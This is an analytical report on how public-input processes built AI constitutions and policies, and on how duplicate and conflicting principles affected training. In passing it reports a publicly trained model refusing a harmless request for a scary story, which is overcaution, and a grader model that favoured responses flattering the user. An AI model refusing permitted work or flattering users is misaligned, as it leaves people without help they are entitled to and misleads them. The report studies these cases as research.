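The model with the smaller constitution performed about as well as the one with the larger constitution. It resisted 68 per cent of attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, against 58 per cent for the other model, and refused slightly fewer harmless requests. It was slightly worse at refusing misuse, and the two were nearly equal in general knowledge and mathematics. Organisers can apparently drop many principles with little loss in performance, but the experiment cannot show whether removing duplicates helped,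 because the number of principles and their content also changed.

The smaller constitution kept all four near-identical principles on non-Western and less industrialised cultures, so their combined share of the draws rose from 7 to 27 per cent. A separate judge compared each model's responses with those of the model before training. Under these four principles, it chose the trained model's response 57 per cent of the time on average for the larger constitution and about 62 per cent for the smaller one. This fits the idea that repetition adds weight. But three other principles in the subset, on equality, ethics and putting humanity first, also became nearly four times as likely to be drawn, and the model's results on them fell slightly. With 300 prompts per principle, chance could explain differences of this size.

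Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the first stage of training and found no significant effect on how harmless the model's rewritten answers were. But all of their principles concerned harmlessness, so the test could not show whether repeating one idea reduces the weight of a different one. In the second stage, they found that drawing from 16 principles produced a notably more robust preference model than using one principle throughout. Several wordings of one idea may therefore be useful in training, even if they are arbitrary as a record of public opinion.

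There is better evidence that weighting in general affects behaviour. Early models in the Anthropic experiment answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. The organisers traced this to the large share of harmlessness examples in the training data and fixed it by giving those examples less weight. In their 2023 post, Huang and colleagues write that the right weighting mattered "a lot more than we anticipated". This weighting was between harmlessness and helpfulness data, not between individual principles.

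Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested much finer weights. They turned the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 into 329 criteria and used 89 of them to score responses. They changed the weights of selected criteria and trained three open models on the highest-scoring responses. Giving more weight to fulfilling requests made the models more helpful and also more harmful. When conservative arguments got more weight and liberal ones less, the models' answers moved to the right, even on political topics left out of the training data, with little effect on harmfulness.

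Gaebler and colleagues set weights directly instead of repeating criteria, and varied those weights enough to move the models across much of the political range of existing models. Merging in the Anthropic experiment changed the share of disability access by little more than one percentage point. Gaebler and colleagues also show that a constitution's wording does not determine what training rewards. When one of their models, Gemma, ranked responses by the constitution, it favoured responses that flattered the user, which the constitution explicitly discourages.

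## Did people agree to statements that contradict each other?

Huang and colleagues identify only one pair of contradictory statements in the Anthropic experiment. One seed statement ranked the common good above individual liberty, and the other ranked liberty first. The two opinion groups did not agree about them, so both fell below the cut-off for group-aware consensus (GAC) and the organisers did not have to choose between them.

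Participants also submitted a statement that the AI should encourage the common good between humans, and another that it must respect human autonomy. Both passed, and the constitution that Anthropic published has a principle derived from each. Voters had rejected two rankings of these values but accepted both values. The constitution favours both and gives no guidance for cases where they conflict, such as when a farmer asks for help to stop a flood barrier that would cross their land.

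Something similar happened with free speech. One of the seeds was that the AI should defend free speech and avoid censorship, even if the content might offend or do harm. It is missing from the constitution, but a principle based on a participant's statement favours the response "most likely to go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter". Unlike the seed, the participant's statement didn't mention possible offence or harm, and people may agree to a value more readily when nobody mentions its downsides. That can't be the whole explanation, because a seed about supporting democracy mentioned no downsides and is also missing.

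### Why a high cut-off keeps contradictions out

If nearly everyone agrees with each of two statements, many people must agree with both. When a share $a$ of voters accept one statement and a share $b$ of the same voters accept the other, the share who accept both is at least

$$a+b-1$$

For example, if 90 per cent of people accepted each of two statements, at most 10 per cent turned down the first and another 10 per cent the second, so at least 80 per cent accepted both.

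To apply this to the Anthropic experiment, one has to convert GAC into overall agreement. The following calculation is new and does not come from the paper. A statement with a GAC of exactly 0.723 has the lowest possible overall agreement when everyone in the smaller group accepts it and 72.3 per cent of the larger group do. The published groups contain 708 and 386 people, so overall agreement is then

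$$\frac{708\times0.723+386}{1{,}094}\approx0.82$$

If at least 82 per cent of voters agreed with each statement that passed, at least 64 per cent (0.82 + 0.82 − 1) would have agreed with both statements in any pair. Agreement in each group also had to be at least 72.3 per cent, so at least 44.6 per cent of each group would have agreed with both.

Two contradictory statements could pass only if most participants contradicted themselves. If nobody accepted both statements, the shares accepting each would add up to at most 1 in each group, so their product would be at most 0.25. Multiplying across the two groups gives a product of at most 0.0625 for the two GAC scores, so at least one score would be 0.25 or lower. Any cut-off above 0.25 would then have excluded at least one of the two statements, and the organisers' cut-off was almost three times as high.

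Statements in tension can easily pass under the same arithmetic. Huang and colleagues measured how divided the votes were with an index that is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agreement and disagreement tie. The median was 0.25, which a statement would get if 85 per cent agreed and 10 per cent disagreed. They took the low figure as a sign of common ground that could guide AI systems. But the index measures division on one statement at a time, and people who agree with almost everything will also agree with many pairs that conflict in some cases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may share a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

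### How many people voted on both statements?

The 64 per cent is an inference, because few participants voted on both statements in any given pair. If a participant votes on $v$ statements chosen at random from 275, the chance that both statements in a particular pair are among them is

$$\frac{v(v-1)}{275\times274}$$

At the published average of 34 votes per person, the chance that a participant voted on both statements is 1.5 per cent, or about 15 of the 1,002 participants. The published totals imply an average of 38 votes, which raises the number to about 19. That is very little data for measuring how many people accept both statements. If the true share were 80 per cent, an estimate from 19 people would have a standard error of about nine percentage points.

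The 64 per cent figure holds only if the people who voted on one statement resembled those who voted on the other. Because Polis prioritises new statements, early and late participants saw somewhat different sets of statements. Some pairs must have had many more than 19 shared voters, and others hardly any.

The two contradictory seed statements are probably among the pairs that more people voted on. Participants normally had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, but there were only 21 statements when voting opened, so the first people to add one had to vote on all 21, including both seeds. The anonymised votes are public, and a researcher could count how many people agreed with both. That count would be the most direct evidence from this experiment on whether individuals contradict themselves, but neither the paper nor the 2023 post gives it.

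### The tensions that passed

Many principles in the finished constitution are usually compatible but sometimes conflict. The table pairs eight of them and gives an invented request for each pair.

| One principle favours the response that | Another favours the response that | They may conflict when a user |
|---|---|---|
| goes along with the conversation "without filter" | least promotes hate speech or harmful ideologies | asks for a joke mocking an ethnic group |
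| is as helpful as possible | is least likely to give information without high confidence in it | wants to know roughly when someone took an old photograph |
| gives balanced information on all sides | keeps to facts rather than opinion | asks whether the moon landings were real |
| is least likely to let someone come to harm through inaction | most respects human autonomy | wants a packing list for a solo winter climb |

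Except in the row on balance and facts, each principle seems to come from a single statement that passed the cut-off by itself. By the calculation above, at least 64 per cent of participants would have accepted both statements in each of those pairs, so most participants probably did agree to statements in tension. They could still be consistent. Someone can want an AI to prevent harm and to respect autonomy, and have a clear view about which matters more to a climber, but nobody asked participants for that view.

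In the case of the joke, the statement behind "without filter" also called for openness and honesty, so some voters may have agreed only with that part. By a hand count, eight other principles in the constitution outweigh the "without filter" principle by favouring the response that is least hateful, toxic, nasty, abusive, harmful or racist, or that least encourages bigotry or hate speech. Suppose the grader gives the joke a probability of 0.9 under the "without filter" principle and 0.1 under each of the other eight. If all nine come up equally often, the labels average 0.19, and the model learns to decline. If the organisers had merged the eight principles into two, the average would have been 0.37. The model would lean towards declining in both cases, but how strongly would depend on whether the organisers merged the repeated principles.

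The principles on balance and facts are compatible on most political questions, where a model can accurately report what each side believes. But when a question has a settled answer, presenting all sides means including a claim that the facts contradict.

Huang and colleagues trace the principle on inaction to the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov ranked the laws, so a robot must obey people unless obedience would break the first law. The public constitution has a version of the first law but no such ranking. A grader might prefer a response that tries to talk the climber out of the trip under the principle on inaction, and the packing list under the principle on autonomy.

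### How the trained model settled some of them

The organisers left trade-offs to the model, so its answers are the only record of how it made them. Huang and colleagues published a small set of answers from the model trained on the public constitution and from the one trained on Anthropic's.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model said it was not, called the evidence overwhelming, and did not present the other side. When asked whether climate change is real, it first disclaimed any judgement, then reported that the scientific consensus "overwhelmingly indicates" that it is real and caused by humans. The evidence is strong in both cases, but the model was more neutral about climate change.

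Huang and colleagues compared both models' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group. They believe it refused to give an opinion on political questions more often, probably because of the principles on impartiality. They suggest that the emphasis on objectivity led the model to support the scientific consensus where there was evidence and to avoid taking sides in more subjective disputes. Many participants might have approved of this approach, but it was not among the statements they voted on.

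In another test, Huang and colleagues quoted the principle about high confidence and asked the models whether they agreed with it. They count the public model's reply as agreement. The reply first endorses accurate and well-evidenced information, but then warns that "withholding or qualifying information simply due to lower confidence" could limit transparency and meaningful exchange. It supports both caution and helpfulness without resolving the tension between them.

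The refusal to write a scary story about death shows that counting principles does not reliably predict what a model will do. One principle in the constitution favours the response that is "least scary", but others favour responses that are helpful, creative, unfiltered and respectful of autonomy, and these all support writing the story. The model declined to provide "graphic depictions of death or violence", which the user had not requested. Principles against violence and for good mental health may have reinforced the one against scariness. The grader may also have had stronger preferences under some principles than under others.

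The model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story. The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the public one probably caused the refusal, though a single answer from each model could also differ by chance. Two of the researchers designed some of the prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the published answers are illustrations and don't measure how often the model favours one principle over another.

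### Two opposite answers about vaccines

In another public process, two contradictory answers received equal support. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes this project, which was funded by one of OpenAI's grants. It used Remesh, an online platform where participants answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. One question was how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus or widespread debate exists.

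One participant answered that an AI should "steer clear of the topic all together" and leave it to the professionals. Another wanted it to give the best possible sources for both sides. Each answer scored 55 per cent among 273 participants, although an AI cannot do both when asked about the topic.

Two answers that each score 0.55 can both have a majority even if hardly anyone is inconsistent. At least 10 per cent of people (0.55 + 0.55 − 1), or about 27, must have agreed with both, but the other 90 per cent could have agreed with exactly one. A simple-majority cut-off would have kept both answers, while the higher cut-off in the Anthropic experiment would have removed them.

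Even the overlap of 10 per cent is uncertain, because the scores are partly predictions. Each participant could vote on only a small fraction of the answers. Remesh used the available votes to predict whether each participant would agree with the rest, a technique called elicitation inference. The main tool for these predictions combines a language model with a statistical model of how people's opinions correlate. Konya and colleagues do not report how many of the 273 people voted on either answer, or on both.

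A published screenshot of the results shows eleven answers, all scoring 55 per cent. They include calls to rely heavily on two public health bodies, to use only information from the American Medical Association, and for nobody to take the vaccine before proper human studies. The screenshot may simply show neighbouring entries in a ranked list. But predicting scores from sparse votes can also pull them towards the average, which would make opposed answers look more equally popular than they are.

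Support across demographic groups also did not clearly favour one statement. Steering clear had the agreement of 59 per cent of men and 51 per cent of women, while giving both sides had the agreement of 53 per cent of men and 57 per cent of women. Konya and colleagues looked for answers with high bridging agreement, which they defined as the lowest support in any demographic group. Among the groups in the screenshot, the lowest figure was 51 per cent for steering clear and 49 per cent for giving both sides. On those figures alone, steering clear would have ranked slightly higher.

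The final policy, revised by experts and other participants, took the opposite approach. Under this policy, when there is no medical consensus, the AI should provide a range of evidence from various sources without claiming a definitive answer. In the last round, 64 per cent supported this clause, the lowest support for any clause in the vaccine policy. It is unclear from this result whether the others wanted the AI to stay silent, back one side, or do something else.

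Konya and colleagues also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, compare every clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it found no conflicts. They did not compare the clauses with one another, but they suggested that a similar tool could check whether a policy contradicts itself.

### What models do when written principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often the seed statements from the Anthropic experiment conflict in practice. They applied all 21 seeds as principles to two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of responses. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response fitted each seed better, if either did.

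In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two seeds favoured different responses. The finished constitution could produce fewer conflicts because it leaves out the two contradictory statements. It could also produce more, because it has 75 principles instead of 21 and Buyl and colleagues count a conflict whenever any two principles disagree.

The researchers then ranked the principles by priority. When two principles favoured different responses, the researchers recorded which response a person or model preferred overall. They calculated the ranking from many such cases, much as chess ratings rank players by their results. In one dataset, which focused on avoiding harm, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese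 company, mostly gave priority to democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views.

Buyl and colleagues compared each model's ranking of principles with people's by calculating the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. On the dataset about harm, GPT-4o differed from people on 35 per cent of pairs, Claude on 37 per cent and DeepSeek on 53 per cent. On the other dataset, the three models differed from people on between 16 and 25 per cent. A model that has to settle trade-offs by itself may therefore settle them differently from people, to a degree that depends on the model and the kind of question.

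Training did not reliably bring models closer to people's ranking. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models, which score responses much as the preference model does in Constitutional AI, on people's choices in the dataset about harm. These differed from people on only 14 and 21 per cent of the pairs. But two open language models trained with such reward models came no closer to people's ranking. One went from differing on 69 per cent of the pairs to 71 per cent, and the other from 39 to 44 per cent. Even if the public decided every trade-off and a preference model learned the decisions, the finished chatbot might not follow them. The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers asked the language models to judge existing responses and did not examine the responses they wrote themselves.

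Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts on a much larger scale. They took 3,307 values that earlier research had found in real conversations with Claude and had language models write requests that force a choice between two of those values. In one request, a user who has to persuade a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that moving to cloud computing will cut IT costs by half.

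The researchers gave more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored each response from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). In more than 70,000 cases the models diverged substantially. Models from the same company often had similar priorities. For example, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's tended to favour efficiency. If this pattern holds for a public constitution, the company that trained the model would partly decide any trade-offs the constitution leaves to the model.

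Companies train their models on different rules, so some differences in their responses are unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues also examined five OpenAI models that share one set of rules, the company's Model Spec, a long public document of detailed instructions and examples. Three models judged whether the responses complied with it: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five. They judged that all five responses broke the rules in 0.7 per cent of cases where the responses were similar, and in 9.7 per cent of cases where they differed most. If five quite different responses all break the rules, there may be no response that satisfies them, and when Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found rules that conflicted.

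Zhang and colleagues also found a conflict on vaccines. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The refusals seem to follow the Model Spec's rules on factual accuracy, but the researchers argue that refusing breaks another rule requiring models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The public constitution has the same tension between keeping to facts and presenting all sides, which the Model Spec's more detailed rules evidently did not remove.

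The judges did not always interpret the rules the same way. Any two agreed on about 70 per cent of responses, and the three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out established theories. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the more general point that the principles people write down can differ significantly from those that take effect.

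Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult, so their figures do not show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. The companies have also since released newer models.

### Asking people which principle should give way

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents now include strategies for resolving conflicts, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). The experiments in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) used a constitution with ten principles, twelve rules on which value takes priority over another, and four conditional or overriding rules. Researchers can also test a drafted constitution for contradictions. One of the evaluation criteria in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) is coherence, meaning that the principles don't contradict each other.

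The 75 principles from the Anthropic experiment form 2,775 pairs, so a public process could not settle every possible conflict in a list that long. Organisers could focus on pairs that often lead to different responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes showing participants examples in which principles contradict each other, so that they can teach the model which principles matter more.

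People can agree on a ranking if it is specific enough. In the vaccine policy by Konya and colleagues, 77 per cent of participants supported a clause under which an AI should prioritise medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two contradict each other. The two rankings that failed in the Anthropic experiment were much broader, since they covered every case in which the common good and individual liberty might conflict.

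## How did grant projects that drafted common rules combine similar views?

The clause that ranks medical journals above pharmaceutical companies comes from Collective Dialogues, one of the grant projects that tried to produce rules most people could support. Konya and colleagues ran the process three times in the US in 2023, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. Organisers reworded and combined what participants wrote, as in the Anthropic experiment, but here the public then voted on the edited text.

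### From answers to clauses

Each run involved three groups of people. The first, of 250 to 300 people, learned about the issue on the Remesh platform, voted on one another's answers and proposed how an AI should behave. A second group of the same size commented on a draft policy, and another 1,000 people voted on the final version. Each run collected about 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes, an average of at most 20 votes per answer, so the agreement scores were based mostly on Remesh's predictions.

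For each question, software selected the answers with the highest bridging agreement across demographic groups. GPT-4 summarised these answers, then wrote policy clauses from the summary, the answers and two sample clauses. Most of the merging probably happened here, since GPT-4 could turn several answers about reliable sources into one clause.

The software then looked for the answer that best supported each clause. GPT-4 rated how strongly the clause followed from that answer, from 0 to 1, and the software multiplied the rating by the answer's bridging agreement to get a justification score. In one published example, a rating of 0.8 and bridging agreement of 0.6 gave a score of 0.48. The participant had written that if a user clearly intends to use vaccine information for a health decision, the AI should prioritise reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional.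 GPT-4 wrote a clause instructing the AI to provide links to reputable sources and peer-reviewed studies. GPT-4 had dropped the participant's condition and added the links and studies.

Repeating an idea did not raise its score, because the score depended on a single supporting answer. The method avoided the accidental weighting that worried the organisers of the Anthropic experiment, but it also ignored how many people had raised an idea unprompted.

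GPT-4 wrote clauses for each question separately, so the same idea could come up several times. Konya and colleagues describe the next step as merging, but it only pooled the clauses into one list and ranked them by justification score. The organisers then chose 7 to 15 clauses by hand from a list that typically had 30 to 40, looking for ones that were "diverse, coherent, and well-justified". A diverse and coherent set should contain few duplicates or contradictions, but the paper does not list the rejected clauses, explain individual choices or include a merging table like the one from the Anthropic experiment.

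Experts whom the organisers had found through personal contacts then suggested revisions. They included doctors, AI policy specialists, UN staff and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan dialogues on vaccines. One draft clause on medical advice mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them. On a doctor's advice, the organisers added a clause ranking sources, with medical society guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. They revised the text again after the second group of participants commented, for example to address the concerns of people who did not support the text.

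### What the final vote added

The last 1,000 participants in each run voted on every clause and on the policy as a whole. The table gives the results, with the number of clauses counted from the published policies.

| Topic | Participants in all rounds | Clauses | Support for the whole policy | Lowest support in any demographic group | Support for individual clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | 11 | 75% | 70% | 63–81% |
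| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | 15 | 81% | 75% | 76–94% |
| Vaccine information | 1,600 | 12 | 78% | 72% | 64–95% |

These voters judged the edited wording itself, which nobody did in the Anthropic experiment. A final vote can also show when editors have moved away from what the public wants. The doctor's suggested ranking of medical sources got 64 per cent, one point above the least popular clause in any of the three policies. Voters may have disliked that order or any fixed order, but the organisers could at least see that the addition was less popular than most of the text around it.

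However, the vote did not change the text. Konya and colleagues set no minimum level of support, so clauses with 63 or 64 per cent stayed in. In its review of the programme, OpenAI also mentions a small group in every session who felt that it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Because the group was small, majority voting produced policies that its members strongly opposed.

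The published support figures are probably somewhat too high. In the final vote on medical advice, 31 per cent of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10 per cent of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey. Among the excited participants, 87 per cent supported the policy, compared with 54 per cent of those who were more concerned than excited. Reweighting the votes to match the Pew survey lowers overall support from 75 per cent to about 66. Konya and colleagues likewise estimate that true support could be as much as 10 per cent lower than they measured.

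### Conflicts that stayed in the policies

When GPT-4 compared the policies with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it rated 13 to 27 per cent of the comparisons as consistent and the rest as neutral. The Declaration has 30 articles, so checking the 12 vaccine clauses against each article would take 360 comparisons. Konya and colleagues suggested checking the clauses against one another but did not do it, though it would have taken only 66 comparisons. They also proposed measuring ambiguity by comparing how different people interpret the policy in various cases.

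A check of the three policies for this report found some conflicts. One vaccine clause ranks doctors' opinions as the least trustworthy of five acceptable kinds of source, while another tells the AI to avoid medical information that isn't peer-reviewed, which, read literally, would exclude most of those opinions. The clauses had 73 and 89 per cent support, and the same people voted on both, so at least 62 per cent (0.73 + 0.89 − 1) must have supported both.

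Under the medical policy, the AI should not give treatment advice when answering general medical questions, but should suggest first aid for minor injuries. A question about a blister could fall under either clause. Under the policy on wars, the AI should not withhold relevant information about historical conflicts, but should avoid specific horrific details. A student writing about a massacre might need those details.

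The clauses also settle some conflicts that short statements on Polis would leave open. Under the medical policy, an AI should not suggest that a user may be dying, except when urging them to call the emergency services. Under the policy on wars, if new unverified information conflicts with older verified information, the AI should give both and point out the conflict. Experts and organisers could add such conditions because they were editing a whole document, and the final voters saw the conditions along with the rules.

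Some repetition also remained, with six of the 15 clauses on wars calling for links to sources. Repetition matters less here than in Constitutional AI, because Konya and colleagues did not train a model by drawing clauses at random. It would matter more if a developer combined the three policies, because all three include a clause about regular updates, which had 85 per cent support on average according to OpenAI, and two include the same ranking of medical sources. Konya and colleagues suggest dividing a large topic among several processes and then reconciling the results, possibly through another dialogue, but they did not try this.

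They also acknowledge that their method does not directly handle questions on which no consensus exists but someone still has to decide. For such cases they propose a more flexible score:

$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j a_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=s_j^{\beta}\,e^{\alpha(b-a_j)}$$

Here $a_j$ is the share of group $j$ that agrees, $s_j$ is the group's share of the population, and $b$ is the lowest agreement in any group. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, the score is overall agreement. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches $b$. Suppose one group makes up 80 per cent of the population and a second group makes up the rest. If 90 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second support a rule, it scores 0.80 with the first setting and close to 0.40 with a very high $\alpha$. A rival rule with 60 per cent support in both groups would lose under the first setting and win under the second, so whoever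 sets $\alpha$ could decide which rule wins.

### Aligned: judging each guideline by itself

Aligned, a platform from Energize AI, collected guidelines from participants and had other people rate them. Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligned* that tests with 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93 per cent overall support. According to *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day*, an attendee's notes from a demonstration of the grant projects, an AI refined the proposed guidelines and avoided partisan language. If the AI did this before people rated the guidelines, they judged the edited wording, as in the final vote of Collective Dialogues.

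The code that Energize AI (2023) published for selecting guidelines adapts the algorithm behind Community Notes, the system that Twitter used to choose which user-written notes to show on posts. It predicts whether user $u$ will rate guideline $g$ as helpful:

$$\hat{y}_{ug}=\mu+i_u+i_g+f_u\cdot f_g$$

The first two terms measure how favourable ratings are in general and how generous this user is. The last term represents viewpoint, and it accounts for much of the pattern when people on one side of a divide like a guideline and those on the other don't. The remaining term, $i_g$, is high only if the guideline is more popular than the users' viewpoints would predict. A guideline is added to the constitution if $i_g$ is above 0.375, at least five people have rated it, and at least 80 per cent of them found it helpful.

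This code never compares one guideline with another, so two wordings of the same popular idea could both pass. Two contradictory guidelines would usually fail if they divided people by viewpoint, but the minimum is only five ratings, so they could pass by chance. If people were evenly split on a guideline, at least four of five random raters would find it helpful about 19 per cent of the time. The guideline would also have to pass the test for $i_g$, and one that contradicts it could pass with five different raters.

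### Recursive Public: grouping statements without rewriting them

Recursive Public did not try to reduce its results to a single set of rules. The think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic technology community vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, ran the project with about 1,000 people. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a first round in which an international group used Polis to say what mattered most in governing AI. The round produced 389 statements. Devine and colleagues do not report how many duplicates, if any, the moderators removed.

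The team kept the 250 statements that had more than five votes and on which more than 75 per cent of voters gave the same answer. That answer could be "disagree", so the results also included proposals that voters clearly rejected, such as a world government. The team then used Talk to the City, a tool that extracts arguments with a language model and groups those with similar meanings. This produced a map of nine topics, with similar statements placed close together. The map kept the statements' original wording instead of replacing similar ones with a single sentence.

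Grouping still required judgement. The tool suggested the labels "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation" for two groups that looked like duplicates. An analyst read the statements and found that one group was mostly about the damage AI does to the environment, while the other was about using AI to protect it. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could legitimately have interpreted the groups differently.

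The team sent a disputed question to a second round instead of choosing a side. It asked 327 young people whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights should depend on the country. The language model Claude sorted their statements into three themes and counted the votes for each:

| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| Adapting to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
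| Careful regulation of AI | 12 | 186 | 13 |

On these figures, universal principles and local adaptation each had more than 70 per cent support, although the two positions are opposed. But the figures cannot be totals of the votes on the statements, because the three themes together have 203 disagreements, while one statement alone, that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights depending on the country, had 207. Devine and colleagues found strong alignment between Claude's summaries and those that people wrote, but do not mention this discrepancy. The votes on individual statements are a better guide, and they show that opposition to local adaptation depended on what it involved. A majority (144 to 106) wanted AI tools to reflect religious traditions in very religious countries, but most rejected following the laws of countries that do not respect human rights.

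In Taiwan, about 40 people discussed the same question in person. The summary lists their agreements alongside their disagreements. For example, most participants wanted users to be able to switch between kinds of answer, but they disagreed about whether models should adapt their answers to location. A developer could let users switch without first settling the disagreement about location.

### Inclusive.AI: spending tokens on statements

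Inclusive.AI tested voting methods that might give underserved groups more influence. According to OpenAI's review, participants could spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt about each. In OpenAI's published transcript of the grant teams' demonstration day, the researchers explain one method, quadratic voting, in which each person's votes for a statement equal the square root of the tokens they spend on it. Four tokens give a statement two votes, and nine give it three.

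With ten tokens, a person who supports both accuracy and helpfulness might put nine on accuracy and one on helpfulness, which gives accuracy three votes and helpfulness one. Organisers would then know which value matters more to that person in general, which they could not learn from votes on Polis. OpenAI reports that people found methods fairer and more democratic when the methods showed how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say.

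OpenAI's review does not mention how the team handled duplicate statements, but duplicates would affect the results under quadratic voting. Suppose a participant has four tokens for honesty and the list contains four versions of "The AI should be honest". Putting all four tokens on one version gives it two votes. Putting one token on each gives every version one vote, so each ranks lower than a single statement would have. If the organisers then merged the versions and added up the votes, honesty would have four votes instead of two. In general, $k$ copies multiply the total by $\sqrt{k}$ when people spread their tokens evenly. Organisers who use quadratic voting therefore have a strong reason to remove duplicates before voting starts.

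### Chain of Alignment: leaving the rules to experts

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), a successor to Collective Dialogues, instead had the public choose objectives for an AI's answers and experts write rules for achieving them. The reasoning is that a vote on a rule mixes what people want with what they expect the rule to do. Two people who both want a user with insomnia to sleep better may propose conflicting rules, because one thinks an AI should suggest a relaxation exercise and the other thinks it should only recommend a doctor.

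The researchers tested the method on three kinds of mental health question: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. For each, about 300 Americans wrote statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values an AI should respect. Only about ten people voted on each of the more than 1,000 statements, and software predicted the other votes. A language model then took the statements with bridging agreement above about 50 per cent and drafted objectives from their distinct ideas, which removed much of the repetition. A group of about seven mental health professionals revised the objectives.

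About 300 other people voted on the revised objectives. In this project, the vote could remove text, because an objective needed more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic group. Konya and colleagues call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary. They are demanding, since nine of the 38 clauses in the three earlier policies had less than 75 per cent support and would have failed.

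Between 96 and 98 per cent of participants supported each final set of objectives, compared with 76 per cent for a mental health policy made with the earlier method. The researchers suspect that support rose because people no longer had to agree on how to achieve their aims. The objectives are also more general than a policy, and few people would vote against a value such as compassion.

This division of labour removes disagreements about methods from the public vote, but objectives can still conflict. For non-urgent problems, one objective is that the user feels validated and reassured, and another is that they do not develop a clinically inaccurate view of mental health. An AI may have to choose between them when someone has wrongly diagnosed themselves. One of the experts' rules deals with a similar conflict by forbidding the AI to promise that a recommendation will improve a user's symptoms,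 though it can say that many people have found the advice helpful but results vary. That may be the right balance, but it was chosen by the experts rather than by public vote.

The experts wrote rules and compressed them until each kind of question had between 9 and 27. They then judged whether each rule would help or hinder each objective. A rule's score for one objective is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hinder, and its overall score, $\phi_r$, is the average across all the objectives. A rule can therefore score highly even if experts expect it to hinder some objectives. If every expert expected a rule to help 12 objectives and hinder the other three, the rule would score 0.6, near the top of the actual range of 0.13 to 0.65.

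To evaluate a response, GPT-4o rated how well it followed each applicable rule, from −1 to 1. The researchers combined these ratings, $a_r$, using the rules' overall scores as weights:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\sum_r a_r\,\phi_r}{\sum_r \phi_r}$$

Duplicate rules would distort this reward much as duplicate principles distort Constitutional AI. A response that fully follows one rule and fully breaks another of equal weight scores 0. If the experts had written the first rule twice, the same response would score 0.33. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes each rule works independently of the others. In a test on 65 responses, the reward still closely matched the experts' judgements, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). Giving every rule the same weight lowered the correlation by only about 0.01.

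The same experts were less reliable when they said which rules they liked. Their initial support for a rule had a weak negative correlation, averaging −0.17, with how useful the rule was for evaluating responses, while their judgements of how the rule would affect the objectives had a correlation of 0.23. The sample was small, but the result supports the idea that liking a rule is different from predicting its effects.

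Participants also ranked the objectives, which could have guided the experts when two objectives conflicted. The researchers used the rankings to order the final list, but the reward gives every objective equal weight. The public did not vote on the experts' rules, which GPT-4o used to judge responses, so the 96 to 98 per cent support applies only to the objectives.

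## Can conflicting views be kept and related instead of removed?

Three other teams with OpenAI funding tried to keep views that a single list of agreed rules would leave out. Democratic Fine-Tuning linked people's values in a network, Generative Social Choice put opposing statements on the same short list, and Case Law for AI Policy collected judgements on particular requests. None needed a single merged text, as the Anthropic experiment did, but each still involved some editing.

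### Interviews instead of votes on statements

Democratic Fine-Tuning comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that principles in the public constitution, such as the one favouring "the most good qualities", are vague, and that a model has no way to choose between principles when several are relevant. They wanted to find out what people pay attention to when making a choice, which they thought would be harder to reduce to a slogan.

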